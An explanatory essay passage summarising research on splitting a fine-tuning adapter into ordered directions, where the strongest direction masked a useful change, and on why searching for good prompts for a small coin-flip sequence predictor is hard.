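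Training can also add a useful change and a harmful one together, as in the adapter trained on corrupted reasoning that improved when compressed. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* splits such an adapter for another model into directions, ordered from strongest to weakest. The original model solved 25.0% of the mathematics problems. It averaged 24.0% with parts of the adapter that included the strongest direction, and 28.7% to 31.8% with parts that started further down the order. The most prominent part of the update had hidden the useful change. The researchers could recognise the useful part because mathematics problems have known answers, but there is no comparable answer key for human values in unfamiliar situations.

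Searching for prompts is similarly difficult. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied predictors of binary sequences in a setting small enough for an exhaustive search. Even then, they could not reliably identify the best prompt, partly because many performed almost equally well. They also warn that short prompts may appear to work well because long ones have not been searched enough.

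In one example from *Why is prompting hard?*, a predictor has learned about coins that land heads either 20% or 70% of the time, and the user wants it to predict one that lands heads 60% of the time. The share of heads in the best prompt had no apparent relation to 60%. The paper attributes such puzzling results to the pretraining data, which users normally can't see. A prompt can only shift the predictor's belief between the two coins it knows. If both are equally likely at first, a prompt with five heads and five tails raises the probability of the 70% coin to about 0.8, so the predictor gives heads a probability of almost exactly 60% on the next flip.

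The predictor has no hypothesis for a 60% coin, even though the prompt seems to have specified one. If six of the next ten flips are heads, as expected on average, the predictor assigns 99% probability to the 70% coin and so predicts heads with probability close to 70%. Anyone who had tested only its first prediction would have concluded that the prompt worked.
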